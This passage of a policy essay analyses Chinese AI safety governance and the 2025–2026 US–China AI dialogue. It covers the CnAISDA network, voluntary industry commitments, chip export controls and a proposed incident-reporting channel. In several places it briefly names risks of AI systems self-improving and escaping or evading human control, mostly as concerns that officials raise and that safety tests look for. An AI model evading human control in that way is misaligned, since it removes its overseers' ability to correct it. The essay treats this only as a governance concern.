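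But Singer and colleagues found that, as of June 2025, CnAISDA had no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Britain's AI safety institute, by comparison, had more than 100 staff and £50 million a year. CnAISDA's website was only in English, and its English name puts safety before development, the reverse of the order in its Chinese name. Some members, such as the Shanghai AI Lab, test models for dangerous abilities, but they were doing so before the network existed. The three researchers thought the government most likely backed CnAISDA because it wanted to participate globally. That motive would explain why the network could represent China abroad without constraining anyone at home.

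Carnegie's researchers proposed judging the network's influence at home by whether top leaders engaged with frontier safety at the World AI Conference in July 2025 and whether concrete commitments followed. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that Premier Li Qiang opened the conference. But an October 2025 AI Frontiers article by the same three researchers describes the commitments as a restatement of the industry's existing safety promises, with marginally more emphasis on frontier risks. Li also backed a new World AI Cooperation Organization. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. A year later TC260 named the new organisation in its framework as a platform for international cooperation.

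In December 2024, a month before Davos, 17 Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei signed a set of AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to fund safety teams, test their models by attacking them, let outsiders oversee their work and do research on frontier safety. An industry alliance that works closely with CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, sponsored the commitments. Concordia AI called them the strongest collective position that Chinese industry had taken on AI safety, but noted that nothing enforced them. CAICT did ask the signatories to report by mid-March 2025 on what they had done. A few Chinese companies also signed the international commitments that began at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, but according to AI Frontiers, none of them had fulfilled those by October 2025.

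The same article states that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round of commitments in July 2025. An unsigned comment below the article calls this "highly misleading". The commenter, who links to a CAICT page as evidence, says the supposed second round was the alliance's plan for future work, which companies had naturally not signed yet, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the first commitments. The comment has less authority because it is anonymous, but it is specific enough to make DeepSeek's absence weak evidence of indifference to safety, and the commitments are voluntary in either version.

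### Growth first

Chinese policy gives priority to development, and officials say so openly. In the same framework that warns of AI improving itself, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the first priority. Through its "AI+" campaign, the government urges every sector of the economy to adopt AI. Liaoning, a northeastern province, responded by setting a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The Carnegie history also quotes a saying common in party circles, which the legal scholar Zhang Linghan used as a title: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Someone who believes this can call for more *anquan* and mean faster AI development.

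A think tank close to the state acknowledged that highly general AI might escape human control, but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. In ChinaTalk's May 2026 discussion, *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, one speaker thought that AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda but that the leaders had not made up their minds about it. Companies have felt free to press ahead with AI development. jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", two months after TC260 urged vigilance about that kind of progress.

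None of this contradicts Ding, who had also described AI mainly as a way to develop the country. But it counts against the stronger claim that China treats safety as a prerequisite, because companies there can release a frontier model without proving that people can control it.

It is harder to say whether China has held back from the disorderly competition that Ding warned about. In DigiChina's forum on the April session, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute pointed to Xi's call for China to master advanced chips and basic software. Triolo thought the leaders probably saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat, and described their attitude as "game on for AI supremacy". Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, read the same summary of the session as evidence that China hoped to win by putting AI to use across the economy, not by racing to build artificial general intelligence.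 If Loke is right, China could push growth hard and still avoid the most dangerous part of the race. But China's drive for its own chips would serve either strategy, so it can't show which one the leaders have chosen.

### Why later policy cannot show what Ding meant

Much of this policy was under way before Ding spoke. At a meeting in July 2024, the party's leadership had called for a system to supervise AI safety, and Concordia AI treats the emergency plan as a further step in carrying out that decision. TC260 had published its first framework that September, and the companies had made their promises in December. Officials would probably have continued this work whatever Ding said in Davos. The earlier work shows that AI safety was on the leadership's agenda when he spoke, which makes real concern more plausible, but an insincere speaker could also have drawn on it.

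The later, stronger statements have separate causes. Chinese models improved greatly in 2025 and 2026, and AI systems began to act on their own as agents. The incidents TC260 describes in version 3.0 gave officials reasons for alarm that Ding did not have. Xi could have become worried about loss of control in 2026 even if nobody on the Standing Committee had thought much about it in January 2025.

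The Carnegie Endowment history offers another explanation for tighter rules. In its account, the party loosens its control over technology when it thinks China is behind and tightens it when it thinks China is strong. DeepSeek's release of its R1 model, in the same month as Ding's speech, restored the leaders' confidence in Chinese AI. More regulation after that might reflect that confidence as much as fear of AI.

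Ding could have been sincere even if policy at home was weak. He may have been worried and lost the argument to colleagues who cared more about growth, or he may have thought strict limits on Chinese companies would be pointless while American ones raced ahead. His warning was about rivalry between countries, and a leader who took it seriously might have put more effort into talks with Washington than into rules for Chinese developers.

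## Whether China wanted talks with the United States on AI risk

Ding proposed rules made under the United Nations, which is not an offer to negotiate with Washington. Analysts who thought he was open to talks with the United States had to infer it from the problem he described, a race between countries. The two countries are building the world's most advanced AI systems, as Sheehan (2026) notes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, so such a race is mostly between them. If China hoped to avoid an arms race, as Concordia AI thought, it needed American agreement.

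The UN also suited Beijing. Every country has one vote in the General Assembly, and most members are developing countries whose support China seeks. The day before Ding spoke, Trump had ordered the United States out of the World Health Organization, a UN agency. A government that wanted credit for proposing cooperation, with little risk that Washington would accept, had good reason to choose the UN.

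Chinese officials have since treated UN talks and talks with the United States as compatible. In September 2026 a reporter asked whether a dialogue with the United States would be enough to govern AI globally. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should be the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Ding's appeal to the UN therefore need not mean he was refusing bilateral talks, though it wasn't a request for them either.

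### Geneva in 2024 and Paris in 2025

The two governments had met once to discuss AI before Ding spoke, in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says the meeting produced no joint statement, cooperation project or rules, and attributes this to tense relations and the sensitivity of AI in both countries. Chinese officials used the meeting to protest against American restrictions on China's AI industry. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* adds that foreign ministry bureaucrats, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation.

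Both sides spoke well of the Geneva meeting and signalled that they wanted to continue, but no second round followed under Biden. He and Xi reached a more definite result in Lima that November, an understanding on nuclear weapons. In January 2025, the Geneva and Lima meetings were better evidence that China was willing to discuss AI with Americans than Ding's remarks in Davos were.

By then the new American administration had little interest in talks on AI risk. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day before Ding's speech. Three weeks later Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. He also warned other countries against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments, which the audience would have understood to include China. The United States then declined to sign the summit statement.

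Chinese leaders could now call for cooperation with little risk of being held to it, because Washington was unlikely to agree. The two governments held no official AI dialogue during the first twenty months of Trump's term, so there was no good test of whether China would have taken part.

### How the dialogue reopened in 2026

The American position shifted after April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to cybersecurity to release publicly. According to ChinaFile, some members of the administration began to think that some regulation might be prudent, and Trump issued an executive order providing for voluntary government oversight in the 30 days before a model's release. Another contributor reports that Chinese officials asked for access to Mythos but did not get it.

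In early May the Wall Street Journal reported that both governments were considering talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed the plan during Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing on 14 and 15 May, and China announced it the following week. Bessent described a narrow aim, a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors" such as terrorists and criminals. China's announcement gave no agenda, but Concordia AI noted that Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had called before the summit for a "race to the top" on safety and said the two sides should "check brakes before setting off". Xie's remark about brakes is close to Ding's line about the motorway, but Xie was plainly talking about the United States.

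The first exchange took place in New York on 20 September, as part of the two countries' trade consultations. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team and Bessent the American one, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi arrived in Washington on a state visit three days later. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that by the end of the visit, the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November.

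The incident channel could become the most demanding part of the agreement. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the channel must not remain a verbal promise. It wanted the two sides to agree on which events a country must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to report. It also wanted a common definition of severe loss of control. Xinhua's announcement included none of these terms. Accepting them would be a credible sign of commitment, since a government that reported a loss of control would be revealing its own developers' failure to a rival.

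Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). According to the Russian state agency Sputnik, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together. Xinhua's readout of the meeting mentions neither agreement. In it, Xi says only that the two countries should communicate more, guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control. It would be unwise to rely heavily on the American accounts until Beijing confirms more.

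The United States has not moved towards the worldwide rules that Ding asked for. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described Trump and Xi as divided over such rules. Three days earlier, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had objected to "exclusive" circles after reports that the United States and nine other countries had signed a declaration on AI.

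### Who runs the dialogue, and whether it has met

Bessent leads the US side. He Lifeng led the Chinese side in September, and Vice Finance Minister Liao Min took part in the early contacts, according to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*. Beijing has said little about who will attend future talks. On 8 October a reporter asked when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would take part. The foreign ministry referred the question to the responsible department without naming it.

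The dialogue has begun if the September exchange counts. China's commerce ministry called that exchange the "first dialogue" on AI under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A Caixin column by Gilad Abiri, published on 24 November, described a round as still planned for that month, and neither government appears to have reported a meeting since. Trump and Xi expect to see each other again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

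Ding has played no visible part in these events. Xinhua's accounts of the White House talks in September and the Shenzhen meeting list He Lifeng among the officials present, but not Ding. Those lists are incomplete, and Ding could have influenced China's preparations through the science commission he heads, but there is no public evidence that he did. The leadership gave the talks to He, the vice premier who handles trade.

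### The suspicion that Beijing wants chips

That choice matters to sceptics because He and Bessent also negotiate over tariffs and other economic disputes. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Chris McGuire, who worked on those controls under Biden, thinks Beijing sees American interest in talks as a chance to extract concessions that would help China catch up, according to Domino Theory, a news site that covered the debate after the May summit. McGuire would combine a narrow safety dialogue with tighter controls, so that the United States could choose its own rules from a position of strength and then press China to adopt them.

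In a policy memo that month, Anthropic made the related argument that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release products sooner and test them less, and both governments will hesitate to regulate. Bessent likewise doubted that the two sides would be having the same discussions if China were far ahead.

Paul Triolo objected that Anthropic had not explained how safety talks would survive the anger that tighter controls would cause. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider loosening controls in exchange for a safety pact, the bargain that McGuire fears. Mallaby calls the controls "an act of aggression" and notes that they did not stop China from building powerful AI.

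Events in November fit the suspicion only partly. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Xi met Trump anyway and again called for coordination on AI. Bessent also said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, which it may buy under licence, because it was building its own supply. If Beijing wanted only chips from the talks, one might have expected it to object more strongly to the new restrictions. But Bessent has an interest in presenting the controls as harmless to diplomacy, and Chinese negotiators may be waiting. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips and export controls remained open after the summit.

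Sceptics also object to how China conducts talks. Critics cited in ChinaFile accuse Beijing of a long history of dissembling in arms control and in communication between the two militaries. China has also halted such talks to punish Washington over other matters. It cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and suspended talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. An AI incident channel would be of little use if Beijing closed it in the same way during a crisis, when the two governments would need it most.

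The complaint about diplomats also still applies. As a vice premier, He Lifeng has far more authority than the officials who went to Geneva, but like them he is not an AI specialist, and neither is Bessent. Seniority helps in reaching an agreement, but working out how to test a model for dangerous abilities requires people who have done such testing.

### Talking without trust

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, accepts much of this pessimism but still favours talks. In July 2026 he proposed "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce the risks of its own AI because that serves its national security, whatever the other does. The most important decisions would be domestic, and binding agreements would be "a bonus". Talks would help each side build safer systems and learn what precautions the other takes.

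In practice, officials and scientists would share warnings about new threats and ways to test whether an AI model can do dangerous things, such as discover new pathogens or evade human control. Some of these methods could also help a rival build more capable AI, so Sheehan would share only those that improve safety much more than capability. Sheehan gives the example of a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable.

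His proposal does not depend on Chinese officials telling the truth about their intentions. He argues that Americans can't simply trust officials who say they take a risk very seriously, but that a long discussion often shows whether they have studied the risk and worked on safeguards. This is a good answer to the problem that officials can easily claim concern they don't have, because detailed answers about test results are hard to give without having run the tests. It works only if Beijing sends people who can give such answers, which makes the sceptics' point about diplomats more important.

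Sheehan opposes any exchange of chips for safety measures, because he thinks a government that adopted such measures as a grudging concession would not keep improving them. If Chinese officials want to discuss only chips, he thinks the United States should walk away. He and McGuire agree that the United States should not loosen chip controls in return for safety talks, though Sheehan's plan doesn't include tightening them.

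Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued that dialogue helps Washington see where Chinese AI is going and what is failing, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. She spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities and even exploiting them. Her argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a good reason to send diplomats who know few technical details.

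Specialists who met at the Brookings Institution in October had low expectations for the November round, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting by sharing limited information about incidents, some of it already public. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought arms control was the wrong model for now because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data needed for such negotiations.

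### Fu Ying and the complaint about American restrictions

Chinese advocates of cooperation tend to see American policy as the obstacle. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, said at a panel in Paris in February 2025 that the worsening relationship was hurting efforts to manage AI's risks while the science was advancing quickly. A year later, at the Munich Security Conference, she urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that gave Beijing a new reason to be afraid.

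Xi made the complaint more gently at the White House, where he told Trump that the two countries should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other. A week later, a commentary from China Economic Net, a state news site, argued more bluntly that barriers to technology and trade raise the cost of innovation everywhere and leave less room for cooperation. It presented the new dialogue as a way out of zero-sum thinking.

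The argument has some merit, because engineers who suspect the other side wants to cripple their industry will be reluctant to describe their models' weaknesses. Chu's remarks suggest they would be right to worry. But the argument also serves China's economic interests. If restrictions are the main obstacle to safety, lifting them counts as a safety measure, and Beijing can ask for chips without appearing to bargain. Americans would find Fu's appeals more persuasive if China offered something that did not depend on the restrictions, such as prompt reports of incidents in its own laboratories.

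### How much the 2026 agreements say about 2025

The agreements give some support to the hopeful reading of Ding's speech. Xi accepted direct talks with Washington while the American president was tightening chip controls, though he still asked for a larger role for the UN. If China's leaders had wanted only a platform for criticising the United States, they could have kept to speeches. Chan thinks the dialogue's official status matters because it shows the leadership's approval, which Chinese officials and scientists need before they can engage.

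But the agreements don't show what China wanted in January 2025, because too much had changed by the time they were made. Washington had gone from dismissing AI safety in Paris to proposing talks about it. Mythos had shown that an American company could hold a tool dangerous to Chinese networks. The best Chinese models had also narrowed the gap with their American rivals on benchmarks, from 15 percent earlier in 2026 to about 3 percent in October, according to Bloomberg Intelligence. Any of these changes could have led a reluctant Chinese government to agree to talks.

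China was also willing to meet before Ding's speech, as the Geneva talks showed, but those talks led to almost nothing. It is harder to tell whether Beijing will accept obligations that require it to give something up, because the 2026 agreements have yet to impose any.
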